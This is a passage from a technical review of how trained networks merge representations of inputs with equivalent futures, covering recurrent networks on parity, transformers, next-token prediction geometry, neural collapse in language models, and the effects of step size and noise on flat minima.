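This example holds N fixed, but in the parity data N falls as sequences get longer. Two sequences of length 5 share 63 continuations, while two of length 10 share only the empty one. Each extra symbol roughly halves N and divides the rest of the expression by G, so the prediction about length requires G to be well below a half. G is far below a half for the network in the experiment, because its initial recurrent weights shrink a typical difference about tenfold, and so its square about a hundredfold, before the ReLU acts.

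Two of the estimates are less reliable than the formula suggests. First, the factor N exaggerates the value of additional data when continuations differ in length. With G = 0.01, one continuation of length 0, two of length 1 and four of length 2 have relative gains of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 each. These gains add up to 1.0204, whereas the rough condition uses N = 7. Second, the initial distance doesn't shrink with length if the last symbols differ. The vectors for 0000 and 0011 differ mainly because of the symbols just read, which have passed through the recurrent map only once or twice. The theory therefore gives a reason for the direction of each effect but doesn't reliably estimate its size.

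### Tests on parity and random automata

The main network had one recurrent layer of 100 units, a squared-error loss and small initial weights (a gain parameter of 0.1). By the end of training, 103,460 pairs of sequences had merged, and the two sequences in every pair agreed on all future outputs.

This perfect score follows almost automatically from a good fit to the training data. If two sequences of different parity had merged, the network would give both the same output and get at least one wrong. The merged pairs also aren't independent, since two clusters of 322 sequences each would alone supply 103,362 of them. Which agreeing pairs merge is more informative than whether merged pairs agree. If the count covers the 2,046 training sequences of a single network, about a tenth of the roughly 1.05 million agreeing pairs merged.

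Van Rossem and Saxe grouped agreeing pairs by the length of the shorter sequence and found, as predicted, that pairs merged only above a threshold length. Many agreeing pairs above that threshold still stayed apart.

The clearest result comes from experiments that varied the amount of training data and the scale of the initial weights. The experimenters tested each trained network on 30 sequences of length 100. With little data or large initial weights, accuracy was at chance (50%). With enough data and small enough initial weights, it jumped to 100%, and the number of states in the extracted automaton fell at the same boundary. Training loss can't easily explain the jump, since every network had fitted its training set with low loss. The result also matches the earlier distinction between the lazy and rich regimes, so it supports the broad role of initial scale more than the specific expression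 N · Gⁿ⁻ᵐ.

Within a single run, the loss on long sequences stayed high while the training loss fell, then dropped for all tested lengths at the same time. The argument about returning branches predicts this, because the automaton determines the outputs on long sequences only once it closes, and then does so for every length together.

The average distance between representations never decreased during training, so shrinking activations can't explain the mergers. Merging pairs moved closer together while the representations as a whole spread out.

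The team repeated the experiments on tasks defined by random automata with one to seven states and reports similar results. Networks with tanh activations also behaved similarly, as did a network with an artificial jump in its output map, though the network with the jump had noisier training. The theory assumes a continuous decoder, so it does not cover that network. The team suggests that mergers still occur there because they need only a tendency for nearby vectors to give similar predictions on average. The initial scale was again chosen for each setting, with gains of 0.025 for the random tasks and 0.01 for tanh.

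A finite automaton that fits the data isn't necessarily the right one. Van Rossem and Saxe state that correctness is guaranteed if the training set contains all sequences up to a length equal to the number of states in the task's automaton. This works for parity, where the current output identifies the class, but not for every task. The multiple-of-three task has three states, so the training set would need all sequences of up to three symbols. In that set, 011 and 1 both have target 0, and there are no continuations of 011. A network could merge the two sequences and fit all the data, yet it would output 0 for 0111, where the target is 1. In general, it is enough for the learned automaton and the task's automaton to agree on all sequences up to a length two less than their combined number of states, which can be long because a learned automaton can have many states.

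### Why states multiply before they merge

At the start of training, the extracted automaton has few states because small weights bring most hidden vectors close together. It then expands into a complete tree with a separate state for each training sequence. States merge only once the training loss approaches zero. A network that ends with a compact automaton therefore first separates sequences that the task does not require it to distinguish.

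The midpoint model can't produce this detour, since the distance between an agreeing pair never grows in it. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore built a second model, in which the linear approximation stays centred on a fixed point and each hidden vector can move at its own speed. They solved the resulting system of nine equations numerically. In this model an agreeing pair can diverge before it merges, but only if its two vectors have different effective learning rates.

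The same mechanism separates two inputs with a shared optimum and unequal curvatures. Here, the unequal speeds come from differences in sequence length. The network applies the recurrent map once per symbol, so the gradient for a hidden vector's weights sums one contribution per symbol, and the effective learning rate should grow in proportion to length.

The observations fit this account qualitatively. As in the numerical solutions, a randomly selected agreeing pair moved apart and then merged, while a disagreeing pair only moved apart. Pairs with a larger difference in length were more likely to separate by at least ten times the merger threshold before merging. Agreeing pairs that first diverged and then merged accounted for all of the later decline in the number of states. The linear approximation also remained reasonable during this temporary separation, since the first-order term of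 the output map for merging pairs was on average at least ten times the second-order term.

Length could also affect the speeds by changing how many training outputs each hidden vector affects. A sequence of three symbols begins 255 of the training sequences, while a sequence of nine symbols begins only three. The model includes only the three continuations that both sequences share and omits the other 252, which affect only the shorter sequence. Both differences grow with the gap in length, so the observed pattern doesn't show which one drives the divergence.

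### Agreeing pairs that stay apart

Most learned automata contain redundant states, separate states with the same outputs after every continuation. The parity network ended with far more than the two states its task requires. Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard procedure for merging redundant states, starts by grouping states by output and splits a group only when some symbol sends its members to different groups. It reduced the learned automaton to the two states of the parity task.

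Redundant states don't harm generalisation, because the automaton only needs enough mergers to close. The theory predicts some of these states, since pairs of short sequences can fail the condition A_high < 0. Van Rossem and Saxe suggest that others remain because the two vectors never come near each other, so an approximation valid at short distances doesn't apply. This explanation is plausible, but it means the theory can predict what happens to a pair only once its vectors are near each other, and can't predict which pairs will get there.

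They infer that two animals might learn different but equivalent versions of one algorithm, so their neural representations could differ even if the animals compute the same thing. The same caution applies when comparing two trained networks.

The approach treats the hidden vectors as particles that interact in pairs. It leaves out interactions among three or more sequences, coupling through shared recurrent weights, and noise and regularisation. Some of these omitted effects could be large. In the parity network, every transition uses the same weight matrix, so training that closes one branch also moves vectors throughout the tree. A fuller theory isn't available yet. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), which analyses how networks learn to combine a series of algebraic operations, calls a comparable theory of learning in recurrent and deep networks "a major open challenge".

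### What transformers merge instead

At each position, a transformer's attention layers can use all earlier symbols, rather than a single vector passed from one symbol to the next. Two sequences may therefore have the same hidden vector at one position and still differ in the information that later positions use, so merging those vectors doesn't create a transition back to an earlier state.

Van Rossem and Saxe looked for mergers in a one-layer transformer trained on subtraction modulo 96. The number of distinct attention patterns first rose and then fell, as the number of states had in the parity network, but the number of distinct hidden vectors did not fall. Modular addition gave the same results. The value matrix, which holds the information that attention passes on, showed a weaker sign of merging, and the key matrix, which helps determine where attention goes, showed none.

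The evidence from attention is suggestive at best, since the state counts depended heavily on the threshold. The experimenters set the threshold at 1.25 times the largest distance at the start of training. With a much larger or smaller value, they found either one state or the maximum number at every epoch. With a fixed threshold, the count also rises when vectors merely grow longer. Because every subtraction question has the same length, the experiment can't show whether merged attention patterns help with longer inputs.

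More recently, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) measured the disadvantage of transformers on tasks like parity in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*. They searched for the smallest training set from which each architecture learned to answer new sequences from the same range of lengths. They compared a six-layer transformer with, among others, a one-layer LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control its memory. The table gives the number of training sequences needed for parity, with lengths drawn evenly from 2 up to a maximum.

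| Architecture and training signal | Up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, final answer only | 37 | 549 | not learned | not learned |
| LSTM, final answer only | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |
| Transformer, answer after every symbol | 27 | 313 | 2,000 | 11,700 |
| LSTM, answer after every symbol | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A training set counted as large enough if at least one of 15 runs succeeded, so these sizes are best cases. Even so, as sequences get longer, the LSTM needs fewer of them when it gets an answer after every symbol, because each sequence gives it more practice at the same step, while the transformer needs many more.

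To test whether the networks reuse what they learn, Ebrahimi and colleagues added up the training sequences needed to learn each length separately and divided the total by the number needed to learn all lengths together. A ratio above 1 means that learning one length helps with others. For addition modulo 5, the recurrent networks had ratios well above 1 with the training signals that suited them best. The transformer's ratio was near or below 1 in every format. It was only 0.28 when the transformer wrote out the intermediate sums before answering, so learning all lengths together took about 3.6 times as many sequences as learning them separately. High ratios coincided with success on lengths beyond the training range. Merging explains both in a recurrent network, because when a long sequence returns to a familiar state, the network reuses a transition it learned from a short one.

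The structure of transformers suggests why they don't do this. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, point out that a layer receives information only from the layers below it. If the state after each symbol depends on the state before it, each update has to take place in a higher layer, and a long enough sequence needs more layers than the network has. Some tasks can be solved without updating the state one symbol at a time. For parity, a network can combine neighbouring symbols in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and cover 1,024 symbols in ten rounds. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof that a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the length is enough for any task that a finite automaton can solve, but they stress that the proof doesn't show that training finds such solutions.

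Repeating the same layers lets a transformer do more updates without additional weights. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, tested this on a task with five coloured balls that change owners through a series of swaps. They trained the model on 2 to 10 swaps and ran its repeated block once per swap. On 11 to 19 swaps, it got the whole arrangement right in 90.6% of cases, compared with 28.1% for an ordinary transformer with a similar amount of computation. On 20 to 40 swaps, the figures were 4.6% and 0%. A larger repeated block raised the 4.6% to 35.1%, but even the best versions were near chance on 40 to 80 swaps. When the input spelled out each swap in several words instead of giving it its own symbol, accuracy beyond the training range fell almost to zero.

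These networks fall far short of the parity network's 10,000 symbols, though the tasks aren't equally hard, since five balls have 120 arrangements and parity has two states. Repeating layers also differs from recurrence over symbols. Mozer and colleagues argue that it still moves the state upward through the layers with every update, so it can't track a state indefinitely. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) describes a second problem. In repeated-layer transformers trained to follow chains of facts, each update slightly degrades the information the next one needs, and the learned computation doesn't reliably repair it. In the parity network, mergers that pull nearby vectors together would repair such damage.

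Transformers can nevertheless treat equivalent sequences alike in their outputs. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested this on models trained to continue games of Othello, where different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. Its compression score measures how consistently a model treats such sequences as equivalent. A model trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 out of 1, while one trained on championship games scored 0.00, the same as an untrained network. The training data can therefore determine whether a transformer treats equivalent sequences alike. Because the score is based on outputs, a high score doesn't require the hidden vectors to have merged.

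## Language-model contexts that predict the same next word

A recurrent network's hidden vector has to carry everything that its later outputs depend on. The last-layer representation of a transformer serves a narrower purpose, because the decoder uses it only to predict the next word. Two contexts with different long-run futures can therefore share an optimum in that layer, as long as the same words come next with the same probabilities. (Models actually predict tokens, which may be fragments of words, but whole words make simpler examples.)

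### A distribution in place of a label

After "a cup of", a text sometimes continues with "tea" and sometimes with "coffee", so the context has no single correct answer. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, handle this by collecting all occurrences of a context into one training item. Context j then has a frequency πⱼ and a soft label pⱼ, which lists the proportion of times each word comes next. With representation hⱼ, decoder W and softmax probabilities s(Wh), the cross-entropy loss is

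L = Σⱼ πⱼ ℓⱼ(hⱼ), where ℓⱼ(h) = −Σ_z pⱼ(z) log s_z(Wh).

The lowest possible value of ℓⱼ is the entropy of pⱼ, so even a perfect model has a positive loss whenever more than one word can come next.

The losses ℓⱼ of different contexts differ only in their soft labels, so two contexts with the same soft label have the same last-layer loss, apart from the factor πⱼ. As with hard labels, each ℓⱼ is convex for a fixed decoder, and its gradient has pⱼ in place of the hard label. At the same representation, the gradients for two contexts differ by Wᵀ(p₂ − p₁). By the earlier bound for convex losses, the free vectors of two contexts with the same frequency π can therefore move apart no faster than π‖Wᵀ(p₂ − p₁)‖, which is small when p₁ and p₂ are nearly equal.

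### Four contexts and three words

A small example has four contexts, "a mug of", "a cup of", "a pot of" and "caught in the", and a vocabulary of "tea", "coffee" and "rain". Each context's representation is a vector (a, b) that training adjusts directly. A fixed decoder gives "tea" the logit b + a/2, "coffee" b − a/2 and "rain" 0, so a is the log-odds of tea over coffee, and b is the average logit of the two drinks minus that of rain. All four vectors start at (0, 0), and "a cup of" is four times as common as each of the other contexts.

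| Context | Tea | Coffee | Rain | Relative frequency | (a, b) at t = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a mug of | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | (0, 6.2) |
| a cup of | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | (0, 7.6) |
| a pot of | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | (2.2, 5.7) |
| caught in the | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, −7.6) |

The mug and the cup are an agreeing pair. If they had started with different values of a, that gap would have closed exponentially. They still end up ln 4 (about 1.39) apart along b, as two inputs with these frequencies did under hard labels, because "rain" never follows either of them. If "rain" followed each 2% of the time and the drinks split the rest equally, both would have a finite optimum at b = ln 24.5 (about 3.2) and would merge there despite their different frequencies.

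The pot should lie close to the mug but not merge with it. Their values of a differ by ln 9, or about 2.2, which the decoder needs to produce odds of nine to one. This difference stays finite while b grows, so the cosine between the pot and the mug rises from 0.93 at t = 1000 to about 0.985 at t = 1,000,000. "Caught in the" moves in the opposite direction, and its distance from the other three grows without limit.

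### Possible words set the direction

When the decoder is trained too, many combinations of decoder and representations produce the same probabilities. Gradient descent tends to reach some of them and not others, and researchers call this tendency its implicit bias. As a proxy for this bias, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues add a small penalty on the squared size of the decoder and the free vectors, then find the best solution as the penalty shrinks to zero.

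In this limit, the table of logits, with one column per context, splits into two parts:

- A finite part sets the differences between the logits of possible next words. For words z and z′ that can both follow context j, the difference is log(pⱼ(z)/pⱼ(z′)).
- A growing part raises all the possible words above the impossible ones. Its direction depends only on which words can follow each context, and not on how often they do.

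The growing part eventually dominates, so the representations of contexts with the same set of possible next words approach the same direction, even if the probabilities of those words differ between contexts. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues call this subspace collapse. In the example, the pot aligns with the mug, while their remaining difference still gives the correct odds.

The angles between other contexts can be predicted from their possible next words. Each context gets a column with a 1 for each possible next word and a 0 for each impossible one. After each column's average is subtracted from its entries, the cosine between two columns gives the predicted angle. The mug context gives (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) and "caught in the" gives (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3), so their cosine is −1. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, two contexts that each allow ten words and share five have a cosine of about 0.5. This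 method is exact for the four contexts above and for some highly symmetric data, but is generally approximate.

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the singular value decomposition to the same centred table. The leading modes separate recognisable groups, such as plant and animal properties, and the singular values indicate how significant each distinction is and how fast the model learns it. Saxe and colleagues found a similar result for linear networks, but here the table records which next words are possible.

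In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) describe each next word by a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal or female, and each context by the concepts it determines. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but not whether it is female. If a context rules out one value of a concept, the probability of the excluded words has to go to zero, which requires ever larger logit differences. When the context vectors are fixed, gradient descent on a simplified version of this problem makes the differences between word vectors parallel for all pairs of words that differ only in that concept. They prove that if the context vectors are also trained, starting from equally long vectors at right angles to one another, the difference between the vectors of contexts with opposite values of the concept aligns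 with the same direction.

This explains why changing one concept might shift many representations in the same way. It doesn't explain why the representations of two contexts merge, because the model assumes that all contexts that determine the same concepts have the same vector. The model also treats vectors as free variables, as the theorems on soft labels do.

Small transformers agree with the soft-label theory. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues trained a four-layer network on about 400 distinct five-word contexts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, until the loss was within about 10⁻⁴ of its lower limit. The pattern of cosines closely resembled the prediction, and contexts such as "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" were closely aligned. A 12-layer network trained on 100 stories gave similar results. But the vocabularies had only 104 and 128 words.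 The first was no larger than its network's width, and the second was half its network's width. The theory also assumes training down to the entropy limit, which the researchers acknowledge state-of-the-art models don't reach.

### Most long contexts occur once

A soft label is an estimate from a finite text. Suppose "a mug of" and "a cup of" have the same true distribution, half tea and half coffee, but each occurs only once. Half the time, one precedes "tea" and the other "coffee", so the two contexts appear to disagree. Even with ten occurrences each, their observed proportions match exactly only 18% of the time. A rare next word may also be missing from the text altogether. There is a 35% chance that coffee never appears in ten occurrences of "a pot of". Under the free-vector theory, coffee then counts as impossible in that context, and the predicted cosine with "a mug of" drops from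 1 to 0.5.

*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) points out that most long contexts in training data are unique, so almost every context has a single observed next word (a hard label) instead of a distribution over next words (a soft label). Neural collapse would then place contexts with different next words equally far apart, however similar their meanings. To find out how related contexts could still end up close together, Zhao and colleagues trained transformers on artificial languages in which every context has exactly one label.

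One language had two colours and four shapes, with a separate label for each of the eight combinations. Each of its 800 contexts contained a unique identifier and a specific shade and shape variant. By epoch 30, contexts that shared a colour or a shape had more similar representations than contexts that shared neither, although no label marked colour or shape separately. By epoch 10,000, this pattern had weakened and the representations mainly reflected the labels. The largest networks showed both stages most clearly, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain the early grouping.

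Two more complex languages gave a similar sequence, but more structure remained at the end. In one of them, the label depended on a tree-like grammar, and networks of width 8 or 16 kept more of the early grouping than wider ones did.

Free vectors can't produce this early stage, since they contain no information about shared colours or shapes. A simpler model can if it has an encoder that adds up one trainable embedding per input word and rescales the sum to length 1. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis prove that, under certain conditions at the start, one gradient step moves this model's similarities toward the shared attributes, and that if training reaches a global minimum, only the label geometry remains. Without the rescaling, the model converges to the attribute geometry instead, so the early grouping lasts.

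These networks saw the same contexts thousands of times, whereas language models see most of their data once or a few times. Short contexts recur in that data, but with different next words. The experiments show that shared inputs can draw the representations of similar contexts together without shared labels, but they do not show that language models would later lose this arrangement.

### How far trained models collapse

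Early measurements suggested that language models move toward neural collapse as they grow. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters on TinyStories and grouped contexts by the word that actually came next. Across 230 models, greater width and longer training gave lower within-class variability, which was associated with better predictions on held-out text. None of the models collapsed completely.

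But their measure exaggerates the trend. It divides the within-class variance by the fourth power of the distance between class means, instead of the usual square. If every activation doubles, the variance quadruples and the fourth power of the distance increases sixteenfold, so the measure falls by three quarters even though relative distances stay the same. Wu and Papyan found that class means grew longer with width and training, so some of the decline could come from the larger scale of the activations alone.

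Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, reports that a measure of this kind produced a false scaling trend, spanning two orders of magnitude, in an earlier version of the paper. The later version uses shares of the total variance, which don't depend on scale. It splits the variance in the second-to-last layer of 14 trained models, measured on Wikipedia text, into three parts: differences between contexts with the same next word, differences between words in the same category, and differences between categories. The categories are ten clusters of class means.

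| Model | Same next word | Words within a category | Between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 91.4% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

The largest Pythia model is no more collapsed than the smallest. In the largest model, the within-class variance is 7.7 times the between-class variance. Rupa counted an image classifier as collapsed when this ratio fell below 0.01. GPT-2 XL is an outlier because its category means lie almost on one line.

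Grouping contexts by the next word that occurred puts "a mug of" and "a pot of" in the same class whenever "tea" comes next, although tea has a probability of 0.5 after the first and 0.9 after the second. A high share in the first column therefore doesn't mean that contexts with the same next-word distribution stay apart. A direct test of merger would have to compare those contexts with each other.

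Abrahao proves that contexts with different predictions need some spread. For two words in a category, let q be the probability of the first word in a given context, out of the two, and let q̄ be its average over contexts. Let I be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from q̄, which measures how much information the context gives about the choice. If the vectors of the two words in the decoder differ by a vector of length at most R, the mean squared distance D of the contexts from their own average satisfies

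D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R².

The proof first shows that information requires q to vary. The sigmoid function that turns a logit into q has a slope of at most 1/4, so a given variation in q requires at least a certain variation in the logits. A linear decoder can produce different logits only from different representations. If tea has probability 0.9 in half the contexts and 0.1 in the other half, then I is 0.37 and D is at least 1.47/R². The variance of the logit difference is then 4.83, about three times its lower bound. In 286 word pairs from four models, Abrahao found that this variance was always above its lower bound, and the median was 21 times the bound.

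The word "forbidden" in the title therefore applies only to contexts with different distributions. If q is the same in every context, I is zero and the bound allows complete merger. Even when I is positive, a tenfold increase in R lowers the required D a hundredfold, so the theorem doesn't explain why the same-word share is around 85%. Abrahao suggests that this variance stores context. The evidence is indirect, since total variance within a category had no consistent relation to the information needed to choose among its words. The spread of the word means did rise with that information in all 16 combinations of model and grouping in the main test.

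In the Pythia models, the share of variance that lies between categories jumped to between 15% and 21% within the first thousand training steps, then fell to between 5% and 7%. In four of the six model sizes, it later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. OLMo-2, another openly documented model family, followed a similar path. The artificial languages showed a similar early peak but not a similar recovery.

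Width also limits collapse. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, many times its width. Spacing the means of K classes evenly takes at least K − 1 dimensions, so such a model can't form the simplex of neural collapse with one class per token. It also can't give every context an arbitrary distribution, because all its logits come from a few thousand dimensions. Contexts with different distributions may therefore have to share more of their representations than they would if the logits could take any values.

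For contexts with equal predictions, however, a small representation width favours merging. Two representations give the same softmax probabilities only if moving from one to the other changes all logits by the same amount. A decoder with far more words than dimensions usually has no direction that does this, unlike an image classifier with hundreds of such directions. Exactly equal predictions then require equal inputs to the decoder. Nearly equal predictions are weaker evidence that the inputs are close, since moving the input in some directions may barely change the decoder's output.

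### The same next word and the same future

"Anna drank a cup of" and "Peter drank a cup of" may predict the same next word, but a later sentence is likely to contain "she" after one and "he" after the other. Later positions in a transformer can look up the name directly, but they can also use the intermediate layers at the word "of", so training adjusts those layers for later predictions too. Each layer adds its output to a running vector, so information kept for later positions can remain in the last layer, even though equal next-word losses do nothing to preserve it there.

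Hidden Markov models make the distinction exact. A hidden Markov model moves at random among hidden states, and each state produces visible symbols with its own probabilities. A reader who knows the model's probabilities can calculate a belief, which is the probability of each state given the symbols so far. If the row vector b is the belief about the current state, and each row of the matrix E contains one state's symbol probabilities, then the distribution of the next symbol is bE. Two contexts with the same belief have the same distribution over the whole future.

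Contexts with the same next-symbol distribution can still give different beliefs about the current state. Suppose states 1 and 2 both always produce "a", but state 1 then leads to a state that produces "b" and state 2 to one that produces "c". Contexts that reveal state 1 have the same next symbol as contexts that reveal state 2, but a different symbol after that. This can't happen if the rows of E are linearly independent, because each next-symbol distribution then comes from only one belief.

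Shai and colleagues found that transformers can represent the geometry of these beliefs. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether a small number of discrete states can also describe a transformer's activations. The symbol sequences came from processes with four hidden states and six symbols. Depending on the condition, the symbols revealed the hidden state clearly, moderately or hardly at all. In each condition, five two-layer transformers learned to predict the next symbol with a loss within about 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible.

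The test divided the activations into four clusters, matched them to the true states, and estimated the probabilities of moving from one cluster to another. The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated probabilities, so lower is better. The last column shows how much more replacing an activation changed the output when the replacement came from a different cluster instead of the same one.

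| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled labels | Extra effect of a different cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.227 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.072 |
| Hardly | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.002 |

In the clearest condition, the clusters fit the process well and affected the output, but an untrained transformer gave almost the same transition probabilities. This happened because recent symbols reveal the state so well that a network with random weights already groups the contexts. Training improved the estimates of the transition probabilities only in the moderate condition. A linear readout of the beliefs explained 92.5% of their variance in the clearest condition, but it did nearly as well on untrained activations.

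An ideal predictor's beliefs about the state vary continuously, so it would not reduce these contexts to four points. After most histories it is partly unsure of the state, and two histories that make the same state most likely can still lead to different predictions. Training should move contexts together when they lead to the same beliefs, but keep contexts with different beliefs apart even within a cluster. Comparing the distances for both kinds of pair before and after training would test this directly, without sorting the activations into four groups.

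## Step size, gradient noise and flat minima

Real training takes steps of finite size and usually computes each one from a small random sample of the data, called a minibatch. Gradient flow leaves out both features. A step that overshoots can separate representations that gradient flow would bring together, and the noise from sampling minibatches can merge ones that would otherwise stay apart.

### Steps that overshoot

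Suppose two free vectors share a quadratic loss with Hessian H and optimum h*. A gradient step moves each vector h to h − ηH(h − h*). Subtracting one update from the other gives

D ← (I − ηH)D,

so a step multiplies the part of D along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. That part shrinks if λ is between 0 and 2/η, and grows if λ is above 2/η. The table follows a difference that starts at 1 for ten steps of size η = 0.1, which correspond to one unit of time under gradient flow.

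| Curvature | Factor per step | Size after ten steps | Size under gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.368 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.00005 |
| 15 | −0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0000003 |
| 20 | −1 | 1 | 0.000000002 |
| 25 | −1.5 | 57.7 | 0.00000000001 |

At a curvature of 15, the two representations swap sides with every step but still converge. At 25, they move apart, even though they have the same target and convex loss.

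The same threshold applies to the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment* (Lowell and Kastner, 2024) expresses the change in the loss after one step as a sum over the eigenvectors of the parameter Hessian. An eigenvector with curvature λ and gradient component c contributes about ηc²(½ηλ − 1), which raises the loss when λ exceeds 2/η. Training tends to increase the largest curvature until it is close to this threshold, a state known as the edge of stability. The loss then falls over time, but not at every step.

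Lowell and Kastner trained six-layer networks with a solver that stays close to gradient flow, and curvature still rose, so finite steps don't cause the rise. They attribute it to the layers becoming aligned, so that a small change near the input along a few directions has a large effect on the output. Training can therefore make a network more sensitive to some differences between inputs while compressing others.

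### A flow that accounts for the step size

For steps well below the threshold, a corrected flow describes gradient descent better than the original one. Let g be the gradient of the loss in the weights θ, and H the parameter Hessian. After a time η, gradient flow reaches θ − ηg + ½η²Hg, up to smaller terms, because the gradient changes along the way. A single step of gradient descent reaches θ − ηg. To remove the difference, add (η/4)‖g‖² to the loss. The gradient of this penalty is (η/2)Hg, which over a time η moves the weights by the missing −½η²Hg. Gradient descent on L therefore approximately follows the flow on

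L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

At a curvature of 1, the corrected flow gives 0.350 after ten steps of size 0.1, close to the true value in the table. But at a curvature of 15, it gives a factor of 0.07 per step instead of the true −0.5. A one-dimensional flow can't cross its optimum, so this correction can't describe training near the edge of stability.

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, attribute this penalty to earlier work and extend it to cover several optimisers. With minibatches, ‖∇L‖² becomes the average squared length of the minibatch gradient, which equals the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance of the minibatch gradient. The full gradient is zero at every minimum, but the variance may not be, so noise can bias training toward some minima over others.

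### Why label noise favours flat minima

Suppose that training uses squared error and one example at a time, and adds a fresh random error with variance σ² to the target at each step. At weights that fit the clean targets, the gradient for input i is the random error times the gradient of the network's output fᵢ, up to sign. The penalty is therefore

(η/4) σ² · (1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇fᵢ‖².

At zero loss, the average in this expression equals the trace of the parameter Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's curvatures along each parameter. Label noise therefore pushes the weights toward flatter minima. Ordinary minibatch noise does so less reliably. Under squared error, each example's gradient is proportional to its remaining error, so minibatch noise disappears once the network fits every example.

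The two-factor model of a pair shows what this does to a distance. As before, a is the distance between the representations, b the decoder's slope, and s the difference between the targets. If e is the current error, including any noise, one gradient step changes a to a + ηeb and b to b + ηea. It follows that

a² − b² ← (1 − η²e²)(a² − b²).

Gradient flow keeps the difference a² − b² constant, but finite steps shrink it slightly while any error remains. For example, an agreeing pair (s = 0) with a² = 3 and b = 0 already has equal predictions, so gradient flow does not move it. If label noise keeps the error at a typical size of 0.5 and η = 0.1, a² − b² halves about every 277 steps, and the pair slowly merges. The merged state is also the flattest minimum, since the trace of the Hessian at zero loss is a² + b².

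### From flat weights to compressed representations

The parameter Hessian and the representation Hessian have a simple relation in a linear layer, h = Wx. Whatever follows the layer, a change ΔW in its weights moves h by ΔWx. For one input, the Hessian in these weights is therefore xxᵀ ⊗ H_h, where H_h is the Hessian in representation space and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. Taking the trace gives

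Tr(H_W) = ‖x‖² Tr(H_h).

In the small network with decoder v = (0.2, 0.1), the trace in the weights and the trace in representation space are both 0.05 for an input of length 1. Doubling the input's length raises the trace in the weights to 0.2 but doesn't change the trace in representation space.

At zero squared error, H_h equals JᵀJ, where J is the derivative of the output with respect to h. Flat weights then imply that the output changes little when the representation moves. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, use this to bound the network's sensitivity to its inputs. The derivative of the output with respect to x is JW, and the derivative with respect to W has length ‖J‖‖x‖. Hence

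‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W‖/‖x‖) · ‖∇_W f‖,

where W is the first layer and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. Averaging over the training inputs then gives

average of ‖∇ₓf(xᵢ)‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · √(average of 1/‖xᵢ‖²) · √S.

Here S is the trace of the parameter Hessian, which Chen and colleagues call sharpness. The bound assumes squared error, a training loss close to zero, and a first layer that is linear before its activation. If ‖W‖ = 2, all inputs have length 10 and S = 25, the average sensitivity is at most 1, so on average a tiny change in an input changes the output by at most the same amount.

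The bound applies only to small changes around a training input, and two photographs of different cats may be too far apart for it to cover. It also limits changes in the output, so extending it to the last hidden layer requires dividing by the smallest singular value of the decoder. With 512 hidden units and 10 outputs, this value is zero because some changes in the hidden layer don't affect the output, and the extended bound is useless. It can still be informative when outputs outnumber hidden units, as they do in language models.

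Chen and colleagues tested the relation on a VGG-11 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with squared error. Larger learning rates and smaller minibatches led to flatter minima and to outputs that were less sensitive to small changes in the inputs. But in one setting, the volume that the network assigns to a small region of inputs kept shrinking after the sharpness had levelled off, so something else must also contribute to the compression. Across sets of 100 networks, sensitivity always correlated positively with sharpness, but it sometimes correlated negatively with the bound because the factor ‖W‖ varied so much. A version that adds up the sensitivities to all the layers' inputs did not have this problem.

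### Flat minima that keep inputs apart

A flatter minimum doesn't always have closer representations, because the trace depends on how a network divides its scale between layers. In the small network with two unit inputs A and B, the trace at zero loss is the mean squared length of the two representations plus ‖v‖². The table compares solutions that all predict 1 for both inputs. The first two solutions keep the representations apart. One has them at (3, 4) and (1.8, 6.4), where the frozen decoder left them, and the other has them at a tenth of those values.

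| Solution | Distance | Relative distance | Trace | Smallest trace after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apart, original scale | 2.68 | 0.46 | 34.65 | 2.63 |
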